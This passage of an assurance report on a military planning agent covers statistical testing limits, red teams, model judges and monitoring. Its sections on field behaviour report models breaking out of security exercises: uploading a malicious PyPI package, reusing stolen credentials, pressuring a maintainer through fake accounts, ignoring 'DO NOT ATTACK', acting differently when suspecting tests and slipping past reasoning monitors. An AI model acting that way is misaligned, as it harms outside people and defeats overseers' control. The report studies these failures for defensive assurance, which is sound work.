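Human staff also filter options, and a commander rarely sees every plan they reject. But the commander can ask several officers, who are likely to disagree. An agent may omit the same kind of option every day, and nobody would notice unless they worked from the original reports.

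Asking the agent to explain itself does not fully solve this. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from a British AI security research programme, warns that AI often generates the explanations, which can hide flaws in its reasoning. The headquarters should therefore link each request to its source reports and show the option of waiting. Once a week, a planner who has not seen the agent's work could develop options from the same reports. The headquarters could count how often the planner found a clearly better option that the agent left out.

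### The Iran operation

The largest public example of AI-assisted targeting is this year's American operation against Iran. Citing the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

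These figures show the scale of the operation but give little evidence of how well people reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so an officer could have had much longer for each target. Assessing the review would require data on how long each officer spent, what information each one saw, how many targets they refused and how many mistakes were found later.

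Kane and Chaudhry infer a risk of excessive trust from language models' fluent recommendations and precise coordinates. The inference is plausible, and the experiments on automation bias give it some support, but it is not evidence that officers in this operation accepted targets without checking them.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Their warning is an argument about what could go wrong, not a finding about any particular strike.

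The same caution applies to the deadly strike on a school in Minab, which Oliverio's report connects with the debate over AI targeting. Neither the deaths nor the use of AI elsewhere in the operation shows that AI helped to select the school. To establish that, investigators would have to find out how the site entered the target list, whether the data on it was out of date, what the software recommended and what the approving officer checked. Outdated data alone would not show that AI was involved, because a human analyst using an old map could just as easily make the same mistake.

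*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Officials could give much more useful answers if commands routinely recorded review times, refusals and later corrections.

### How many requests one officer can judge

If one officer reviews all 60 of the agent's daily requests in a 12-hour shift, the officer has 12 minutes for each. If the agent submitted 300 requests, the officer would have 2.4 minutes for each and no time for anything else. At three minutes each, 300 reviews would take 15 hours, which is longer than the shift.

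Even a good officer misses some faults. If 2% of the 60 requests are faulty and the officer catches 80% of them, the number that pass each day is:

```
60 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.24
```

That is about one every four days. The result is worse if the load grows or the officer pays less attention:

| Requests per shift | Time for each | Faulty requests | Pass if the officer catches 80% | Pass if the officer catches 50% |
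|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 minutes | 1.2 a day | 0.24 a day | 0.6 a day |
| 300 | 2.4 minutes | 6 a day | 1.2 a day | 3 a day |

The average time also hides busy periods. If ten urgent requests arrived together and each needed three minutes, only the first would meet the headquarters' five-minute limit.

Unnecessary requests use up attention as well as time. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), a Military Times opinion article, describes a medical treatment machine that often stopped with an unclear error message and prompted its operator to press "P" to proceed. Operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

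The approval threshold therefore limits the officer's workload as well as the risk. With the trigger of 2.7 from the earlier example, only about 13 of the 60 requests would reach the officer, who could spend nearly an hour on each.

A second officer could help, but only by working independently. If each officer caught 80% of faults and their mistakes were unrelated, 4% of faults would get past both, or about one faulty request every three weeks. If both relied on the same misleading summary, the second review might catch almost nothing that the first had missed.

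Improving the agent can make the officer's check weaker. Suppose the agent's fault rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, and the officer came to trust it so much that the share of faults caught fell from 80% to 40%. Only 0.18 faulty requests a day would pass, down from 0.24, so the headquarters would be safer overall. But it could no longer count on the officer to catch most faults. If an enemy's planted text pushed the fault rate back to 2%, 0.72 faulty requests a day would pass, three times as many as before the agent improved.

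### Measuring the quality of approval

The most direct measure is how often officers refuse faulty requests that testers have inserted. The aircraft experiments similarly gave participants wrong advice at random. At the headquarters, a tester might write a request to move a drone that a patrol depends on, and state in the summary that no unit is affected. The patrol schedule would show that the summary is wrong.

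Each test request needs a mark that the officer can't see, because the tasking system must refuse the request even if the officer approves it. Officers should know that tests take place but not when. Testers should include subtle faults, because a high score on obvious faults alone would give false reassurance. They should also run most tests in exercises or quiet periods, so that test requests don't delay real ones.

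Inserted faults measure the result of a review. Other measures can help to explain a poor result. The figures below are illustrative:

| Subject | Claim | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Officers refuse at least 80% of inserted faulty requests and at most 5% of sound ones. | The inserted faults are easier than real ones. |
| Independent information | Officers open at least one source besides the agent's summary before each approval. | An officer opens the source without reading it. |
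| Time | Officers spend at least one minute on every serious request. | The request was on the screen while the officer took a phone call. |
| Competence | In exercises, officers correctly predict what an approval will cause at least 95% of the time. | The exercises leave out unusual modes, such as the one that fired on the F-18. |
| Authority | Officers record a reason for every refusal, and senior staff overrule at most one refusal in 20. | Officers avoid refusals that they expect senior staff to overrule. |
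| Load | No officer receives more than ten serious requests in an hour. | The officer has other duties at the same time. |

The detection claim needs both of its figures, because an officer who refused everything would catch every fault. The claim also helps the headquarters interpret its refusal rate. With 60 requests a day, 2% of them faulty, an officer who only just met the claim would refuse about four a day, of which only one would be faulty. An officer who refused nothing for a month would almost certainly have approved some faulty requests.

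A falling refusal rate is harder to interpret, because either the agent has improved or the officer has become less careful. If officers still catch 80% of the inserted faults, the agent has probably improved. The recorded reasons can also show engineers what information the agent lacks.

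## How much can testing prove about a bound?

Several claims about R1 and R2 include a permitted failure rate, such as one disclosure in 10,000 summaries. Testers can check a rate by running trials and counting the failures. Even if they find none, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can claim. The result also depends on whether the trials resemble real use and whether the reviewers would notice a failure.

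### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the example system discloses national-only information in a proportion *p* of its summaries, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers need so many trials that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)  ≈  3 / p
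```

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. It also works in reverse, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without that complication, a surgeon still cannot rule out a rate of about 3%.

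| Claim, at 95% confidence | Highest rate allowed | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system grades at most one serious request in 1,000 too low. | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 20 months, at five serious requests a day |
| The system discloses something in at most one summary in 10,000. | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days, at 200 summaries a day |
| The system has a 95% chance of a year with no disclosure. | 7 in 10 million | About 4.3 million | 58 years, at 200 summaries a day |

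The grading claim needs the fewest trials, but serious requests are rare, so the headquarters would have to invent most of the ones it tests. If two officers each spent three minutes scoring every request, the work would take about 300 hours.

Testing R1's limit is also feasible, at about 1,500 hours of an officer's time. But a system at that limit would still disclose something every 50 days on average, and its chance of a year without a disclosure would be less than one in 1,000. A commander who wants a 95% chance of a clean year needs (1 − *p*)⁷³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95, which gives a rate of 7 in 10 million. Testing for that rate would require an officer to read 4.3 million summaries, which at three minutes each would take more than 100 working years.

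A system with a true disclosure rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the R1 limit, would still have a 26% chance of at least one disclosure in 29,956 trials, and so of failing the test. If the testers found exactly one, they would need about 47,400 trials in total to support the same limit. They should decide how to handle failures before testing starts, because a team that extends the test after each failure no longer has 95% confidence in a pass.

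### Why a clean year depends on enforcement

The classic statement of this problem concerns aircraft. Regulators wanted critical flight computers to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a program can conclude from a spell without failures. After *t₀* failure-free hours, they calculated, the chance of a further *t* failure-free hours is:

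```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To show an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to watch it run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

The formula works for summaries as well as hours. After 29,956 clean trials, the example system would have a 29% chance of a clean year. A 95% chance would take about 1.4 million clean trials. The zero-failure rule requires 4.3 million because it is designed to rule out a failure rate just above the limit, while this formula averages over the possible rates. Neither number is practical if officers have to review every summary.

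Testers can also find faults and fix them, but further testing brings less and less improvement. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the team needs fresh evidence after each one. This is a particular problem with language models, because retraining a model to prevent one disclosure may change what it writes about every other report.

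According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also accepts that such testing can very rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Enforcement can avoid the limits of testing because it supports a different kind of claim. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) distinguishes evidence that a program fails rarely from evidence that it contains no faults, which it calls evidence for the program's "probability of perfection". Suppose reviewers have good grounds to be 95% sure that no unreleased text can get past the guard. The chance of a year without that kind of disclosure is then at least 95%, whether the agent sends 200 summaries a day or 20,000. Reviewers can examine a small program closely enough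 to gain such confidence, but not a language model.

They still have to justify the 95%. According to the 1993 paper, a development method that has succeeded in all *n* past projects has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again, on that evidence alone. To reach 95% this way, a supplier would need to have built 18 flawless guards similar to the new one. A mathematical proof can add much more confidence, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. R1 would still need some measurement, because a guard cannot correct a wrong label.

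Other writers have said that the two set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The two reject this reading because the limit depends on the system and the budget. Cheap computing now allows far more trials than in 1993. As the number of trials grows, they argue, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct.

### When trials resemble one another

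The zero-failure rule assumes that every trial is independent. In practice, testers often write a few hundred scenarios and run each one many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. These repeats are less informative than new scenarios. An agent that handles the ship's position safely once will probably do so again. A common correction is:

```
effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
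```

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the results are:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total trials | Effective trials | Upper limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
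| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 15,800 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 2,970 | 1 in 990 |

A report of "30,000 clean trials" could therefore support R1's limit or miss it by a factor of about 11. Running the 300 scenarios ten times as often would barely increase the effective total, which repeats alone cannot raise above 3,000.

The correction is only a rule of thumb for failures this rare. Testers cannot tell from clean trials whether failures cluster, but they could estimate the correlation from a more common event, such as the guard blocking a draft. Anthropic noted the same problem when it investigated several security incidents this year. It said that drawing more samples from the same actions would have added very little precision because they "highly correlate". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the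 British government, has published HiBayES, a statistical tool for results that are correlated in this way.

Live summaries can be related too. If all 200 summaries from one day draw on the same reports, a quiet month may produce thousands of clean summaries but few real tests of the boundary.

### Work outside the envelope

A clean trial also reveals little about inputs that the testers left out. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to include this risk in the calculation. Let *q* be the proportion of real uses that fall outside the tested conditions. Since nobody has tested those uses, they assume that the system fails in all of them:

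```
overall limit = test limit × (1 − q) + q
```

The paper's example is a car that has to recognise stop signs on German roads and may miss at most 20 in 10,000. If 5 in 10,000 uses are outside the tested conditions, perhaps because the driver has crossed into France, the tests have to show a miss rate of at most about 15 in 10,000.

R1 leaves much less room for untested sources. If one summary in 20,000, or about one every 100 days, used a type of source that the trials had not covered, that would use up half of R1's allowance, and the testers would need about 59,900 clean trials instead of 29,956. At one in 10,000, no amount of testing would be enough. The worst-case assumption is harsh, but the headquarters can avoid most of its effect by having a program reject any report that does not come from a listed source.

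### Attackers and red teams

An enemy will choose messages that work, so random trials cannot establish a limit on what the enemy could achieve. Suppose one in a million possible wordings of a planted message would make the agent disclose a ship's position. A trial of 30,000 random wordings would have about a 3% chance of including one of them. An enemy who found one could use it every day, and nearly every summary based on that message might then contain a disclosure. If the headquarters uses a commercial model, the enemy may be able to buy the same model and search for the wording in private.

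Software can do much of the searching. In February, UK AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, texts that get a model to ignore its restrictions across many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems.

Headquarters can do some of this searching first by employing a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. A successful attack gives the engineers a specific fault to fix. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. The attempts are not a random sample, so there is no equivalent of 3/*n*, and the claim has to describe the effort instead, as in "Six testers who knew the design and had a copy of the model caused no disclosure in 30 days." An enemy might have more people and several years, and so might succeed where the testers failed.

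If the red team uses AI agents, the claim should also include their computing budget. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable agents appear to be. The headquarters could also hide ten known weaknesses in the test version. If the team finds only four of them, it has probably missed some unknown ones too.

### Behaviour in tests and in the field

Even realistic trials may not predict how an agent will behave in service, because a language model's input can include signs that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently when those signs are present, its failure rate in trials may differ from its failure rate in service. Two investigations this autumn examined failures that arose in tests but affected real systems.

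In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, in which the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

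Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that the targets were simulated. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the incident's tool outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its written reasoning after only 1% of its actions.

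The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

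In an experiment relevant to long planning tasks, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A headquarters that tested an instruction about national-only information on short tasks could therefore see much better results than it would get over a whole watch.

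These rates do not apply directly to a planning agent. The models had orders to attack a target and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its tests before release had shown no sign of misconduct this serious, and had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. A planning agent could also face a task with no permitted solution if an officer asked it to tell allies which road was safe and the only report on the roads was national-only.

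In a related UK AISI incident in July, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. This time, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

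Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run with simulated tools. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

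This means testers can't verify R1 just by asking the planning agent whether a ship's position is national-only. If it answered correctly 10,000 times, they would learn how it answers that question, but not whether it would leave the position out of a summary.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. If the 100 scenarios count as 100 independent trials, a model that made no attempts could still have a true rate of up to 3%.

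The two clean results also had different causes. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where there were fewer. Opus 5.5's mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement this explained. Hiding a test from a model may be difficult. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

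A headquarters can reduce the difference by running the agent on live reports, so that its inputs are the same as in service, and holding back everything it produces. Engineers should physically disconnect the coalition network during such a trial, since both incidents became serious only because the agents could reach real systems.

### Model judges

Officers could not read millions of trial summaries, so testers will want a language model to judge them. If the judge misses disclosures, it makes the system look safer than it is. If it catches a share *s* of them, *n* trials without an alarm support an upper limit of about 3/(*s* × *n*) on the disclosure rate. At *s* = 50%, R1 would need about 59,900 trials without an alarm.

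Testers can measure the judge's miss rate with planted disclosures. By the zero-failure rule, if the judge catches all of 29 independent examples, its miss rate is at most 10% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, it has to catch all of 299. A 10% miss rate would raise the number of clean trials needed for R1 to about 33,300. That figure is probably a little too cautious, because combining such limits makes the result more conservative, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. But planted disclosures may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the test would understate the miss rate.

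False alarms are less of a problem. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of 29,956 clean summaries would give the officers about 300 to check, which would take 15 hours, compared with 1,500 hours to check them all. That saving makes a judge worth using if its miss rate is low.

The incidents are discouraging on that point. Anthropic's first scan used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for runs that could have reached the internet, but it missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another type of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's products, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. These cases are too few to give a miss rate, but they suggest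 that a judge for R1, like FlowSeal's checker, should work from the message and the source records alone.

Anthropic relied heavily on model judges in its own assessment and could not check all their verdicts by hand, so its percentages are less certain than they look. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a judge's errors are likely to affect both in similar ways. A headquarters could likewise use a judge to test whether a new version of the agent discloses more than the old one. R1 sets an absolute rate, though, so officers would still need to check a random sample of the summaries the judge had passed.

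### What military evaluation leaves out

When a headquarters buys a language model, others have already tested it extensively, but mostly for other purposes. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, point out that AI companies set most of their own safety standards. New laws and company tests concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

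Government institutes fill some of the gaps. UK AISI's published work includes studies of cyberattacks, biology, persuasion and agent monitoring. An international exercise in 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, which is closer to R1. But only the headquarters has the classification guide and the list of forbidden combinations that its agent must respect.

Most company tests also take place in controlled, static conditions. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such tests reveal little about operations, where people work under time pressure within a chain of command and may rely too much on the software. They want evaluators to test the model together with its data, its screens, the officers who use it and the pace of their work. For R2, that would mean testing the system's grading and the officer's review together, including at busy times.

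Few results from military use are public, and those that are can measure the wrong thing. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians reported that new software, including an addition to Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures speed, not whether the information was more accurate. The centre now has less capacity to look into such questions because its staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

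Shoker and Dorsey criticize how armed forces use AI in targeting, and they rely on public information, which excludes any classified tests. A risk owner who wants to rely on classified tests should ask to see the scenarios, the number of independent trials and the method used to find failures. Without these details, even a perfect score could not support a limit of one in 10,000.

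## What does the complete case look like, and when does it expire?

The claims, mechanisms and tests for the example system can now go into one assurance case. The risk owner has to judge which of its claims hold and what use of the agent they justify. That judgement is valid only for a limited time, because the agent, the coalition and the enemy will all change after approval.

### The assembled case

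The results in this tree are invented. "Open" marks a defeater that the team has not yet answered.

```
TOP CLAIM  Until 30 June, build 14 of the planning agent keeps this
headquarters' plans up to date and meets R1 and R2 in its envelope.
|
|-- USE   Planners find the plans current in 95% of weekly checks.
|
|-- R1    No unreleased national-only information reaches the
|   |     coalition network.
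|   |
|   |-- R1.1  The coalition instance reads no national-only reports.
|   |     Enforcement  Separate memory, tools and logs; access check
|   |     Tests        60 attempts to pass data across; none worked
|   |     Assumption   Labels on reports are correct
|   |     Defeater     OPEN: staff checked only 3,000 labels
|   |
|   |-- R1.2  At most 1 summary in 10,000 expresses a listed fact or
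|   |         completes a listed combination.
|   |     Enforcement  Guard searches for both
|   |     Tests        31,000 separate trials; no disclosure
|   |     Human        Reviewers caught all 299 planted disclosures
|   |     Remaining    An enemy with more time than the red team
|   |
|   |-- R1.3  Each release covers one exact text or listed decision.
|         Enforcement  Guard compares the text with the release
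|         Human        Officers refused 46 of 50 improper releases
|         Remaining    An officer releases too much
|
|-- R2    No serious request goes out without a named officer's
    |     approval.
    |
    |-- R2.1  The tasking system sends no request that it has graded
    |         as serious without a valid approval.
    |         *** WELL SUPPORTED ***
    |     Enforcement  Code review; no other route to the units
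    |     Tests        2,000 missing, expired, copied or altered
    |                  approvals; the system refused them all
    |     Assumption   Officers keep their signing keys safe
    |     Defeater     ANSWERED: engineers removed an old email link
    |
    |-- R2.2  The system grades at most 1 serious request in 1,000
    |         too low.
    |         *** NOT SUPPORTED ***
    |     Tests        600 serious requests; none graded too low
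    |     Human        Two officers scored each request
    |     Defeater     OPEN: 600 trials support only 1 in 200
    |
    |-- R2.3  Officers refuse at least 80% of faulty requests.
          Human        Officers refused 104 of 120 inserted faults
          Defeater     OPEN: no test took place at night
```

The top claim specifies a build and an end date because a case without them is hard to apply. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The published case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. For the planning agent, "build 14" should cover all of these, along with the guard's list of facts and the rules for grading requests.

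R2.1 is well supported because its evidence concerns a small program and a network that reviewers can inspect. The search for defeaters also found a real one, an email link that bypassed the tasking system, and the engineers removed it.

R2.2 has no failures against it, but far too few trials. At five serious requests a day, a rate of one in 200 would let about nine a year go out without an officer seeing them. The team could spend another 240 officer-hours scoring requests. Meanwhile, the risk owner could approve a narrower use that depends less on the grading:

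- The agent may submit a request without approval only if it is for a delivery within the rear area that starts at least six hours later and leaves every unit with two days' fuel.
- The tasking system treats every other request as serious.
- The coalition instance reads only eight sources that never carry national-only reports, because the team has not shown that the labels in mixed sources are reliable enough.
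- Officers approve requests only during the day until the team has tested them at night.

A small program can apply the delivery rule exactly, so R2.1 now provides most of the assurance that R2.2 could not. If 35 of the 60 daily requests are such deliveries, officers must review the other 25, which takes 75 minutes at three minutes each. The summaries also omit any releasable report from a mixed source. A rear-area delivery could still be serious in unusual circumstances, but the fuel limit and the six-hour delay reduce the harm it could do.

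### Where the two bounds interact

A design that helps with R1 can make R2 harder to meet, and vice versa. Suppose the agent asks to move drone 7 because of an informant's report, and Major Hale is not cleared for reports from informants. Showing Hale the report would reveal what the compartment exists to protect, but hiding it would mean Hale has to approve the move without knowing the reason. The tasking system could instead combine the labels of all the reports behind a request and send the request to an officer cleared for all of them. This would cause delays. If only two of the eight approving officers have the clearance, some shifts will have nobody who can approve the request.

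Releasing information can itself be a serious action. If the headquarters wrongly advises its allies to take the coast road, they may send convoys along it and people could die. R2 does not cover this because a summary is not a tasking request. The headquarters could require two signatures on any release that recommends an action. A release officer would confirm that allies may have the information, and an operations officer would judge what could happen if they acted on it. With 20 such releases a day, the second signature would take another hour of an officer's time, and each release would have to wait for both officers.

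The audit log creates a different conflict, because the evidence that the system met both bounds is itself sensitive. The log has to record what the agent read, which drafts the guard blocked and why officers approved each request. The blocked drafts alone amount to a collection of the headquarters' secrets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) warns that combining classified data can raise the classification of a model built on it, and combining these records can raise the classification of the log for the same reason.

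The headquarters could keep two logs. One would contain times, decisions and a hash of each text, so reviewers could check that an approval matched a request. The other would contain the full texts, and two cleared officers would have to open it together. The hash should depend on a secret key, or somebody could try likely requests until one produced the same hash. But most reviewers could then no longer judge whether a summary was harmless, and investigations would take longer.

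Refusing by default protects R2 but can delay urgent defence, as when the patrol needs to move while the approving officer is asleep. JSP 936 requires teams to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means continuing to work after a fault. The headquarters could approve a few protective actions in advance. For example, each morning an officer could sign a single-use approval for each patrol to withdraw along a named route if two independent sources report incoming fire. This would take time every day, and an enemy who faked both reports could make a patrol leave its post.

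### How evidence goes out of date

An approval can become invalid within minutes. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes a system that rechecks the facts behind each approval just before the action goes out, as the approval record for drone 7 does. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the result does not show how often approvals go out of date in practice. The action that was caught too late matters most for R2, which covers requests to fire weapons.

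Test results usually last longer, but many events can make them irrelevant:

| Event | Example | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model gives allies more advice than the old one did. | R1.2, R2.2 and R2.3 |
| New tool | A mapping service keeps a history of both instances' searches. | R1.1, and R2.1 if the tool can reach units |
| New data source | The agent starts to read intercepted radio messages, which an enemy can write. | R1.1, R1.2 and R2.2 |
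| New coalition partner | A fifth nation joins and can read the stored summaries. | All of R1 |
| New mission | The headquarters moves from delivering aid to defending a border. | R2.2, R2.3 and both lists of dangerous combinations |
| New threat | The enemy obtains a copy of the same model. | R1.2 and R2.2 |
| Accumulated memory | The agent has stored which arguments persuaded officers to approve its requests. | R1.2, R2.2 and R2.3 |
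| New knowledge | Another headquarters finds that the same model reveals dates. | Any claim that the fault affects |

A change does not always require redoing the whole case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests checking whether an updated component still keeps its "interface contract", meaning what it guarantees to the rest of the system. If it does, the team may need to reassess only that component. A new mapping tool might qualify if it returned the same fields as the old one, but not if it also stored searches, because it could then connect the two instances. The paper notes that engineers still lack principled rules for such decisions.

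*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a new partner's national system joining a coalition network and bringing its own rules of engagement, classification rules and chain of authority. Engineers may record this as a technical connection, but it also changes who exchanges information with whom and which nation is accountable for the result.

American policy on autonomous weapons already contains a list of this kind. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, quotes a clause in Directive 3000.09 that requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier review. The clause would be a sensible starting point for the planning agent, although it does not apply to it.

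Kwik, a legal scholar, argues that such clauses do not cover changes in what people know. In a hypothetical example, officers under pressure write urgent prompts to a targeting adviser built on a language model. The urgency leads the model to put speed before accuracy, and it recommends civilians as targets. The model always had this tendency, so neither the software nor its surroundings have changed when somebody discovers the problem, and a rule that requires such a change would never reopen the case.

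### Memory with no declared change

Changes in an agent's accumulated memory are harder to manage than a software update because nobody announces them. The headquarters could clear the memory after each watch, but that would delete context useful to the next officer along with the agent's old guesses.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests keeping a frozen "reference twin", a copy of the agent with its original model, settings and starting memory. Testers periodically give the twin a sample of the live inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, testers also need to know how often two runs of the twin differ. If they recommend different roads in 4% of cases, and the agent differs from the twin in 12%, the agent's memory is probably affecting its advice.

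The comparison cannot show whether the change is an improvement. To find the cause, testers can replace one part of the memory at a time and rerun the task. They also have to make sure a correction reaches every place the agent used the old fact. If an officer deletes a false report of a minefield, the warning may remain in a summary, a stored plan and the agent's notes for the next watch.

### Monitoring and fixed expiry dates

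*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, lists what a monitor should specify. For one assumption in the example system, the specification might be:

```
ASSUMPTION  The coalition instance reads only the eight listed sources
SIGNAL      The source of each report, at every read
LIMIT       One report from any other source
RESPONSE    Stop coalition summaries within one minute
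AUTHORITY   The security officer decides when they may restart
```

A lack of alarms does not prove that the assumption holds, because the monitor may have stopped working. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends three states for an assumption: established, violated and unknown. Missing or old data should count as unknown, and the design should include a response to that state. For the monitor above, the safe response would be to stop the summaries until the data returned.

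The paper also points out that periodic monitoring cannot protect against a failure that develops quickly before an irreversible action. A monitor that checks once a minute could miss a summary that is sent after ten seconds. So the guard and the tasking system have to check each message or request as it goes out, while monitors look for slower changes in the assumptions behind those checks.

Counting disclosures is a poor way to notice slow changes. Suppose an update raises the disclosure rate to one in 1,000, ten times the limit, and an officer reads 20 of the 200 summaries each day. The officer would find one disclosure every 50 days on average, and by then about ten would have reached the allies. Counting more frequent events gives earlier warning. If the guard usually blocks two drafts a day and then blocks 40 in a week, something has probably changed, although the cause could be the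 week's news rather than the agent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly treats frequent interventions by safety filters as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins.

A fixed expiry date covers changes that no monitor detects. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals as well as after major changes and newly discovered risks. However, repeating all 31,000 summary trials every six months would take about 3,100 officer-hours a year, the work of nearly two full-time officers. Replacing a sixth of the trials each month would take the same number of hours, but would avoid relying on a single large test that was almost six months old.

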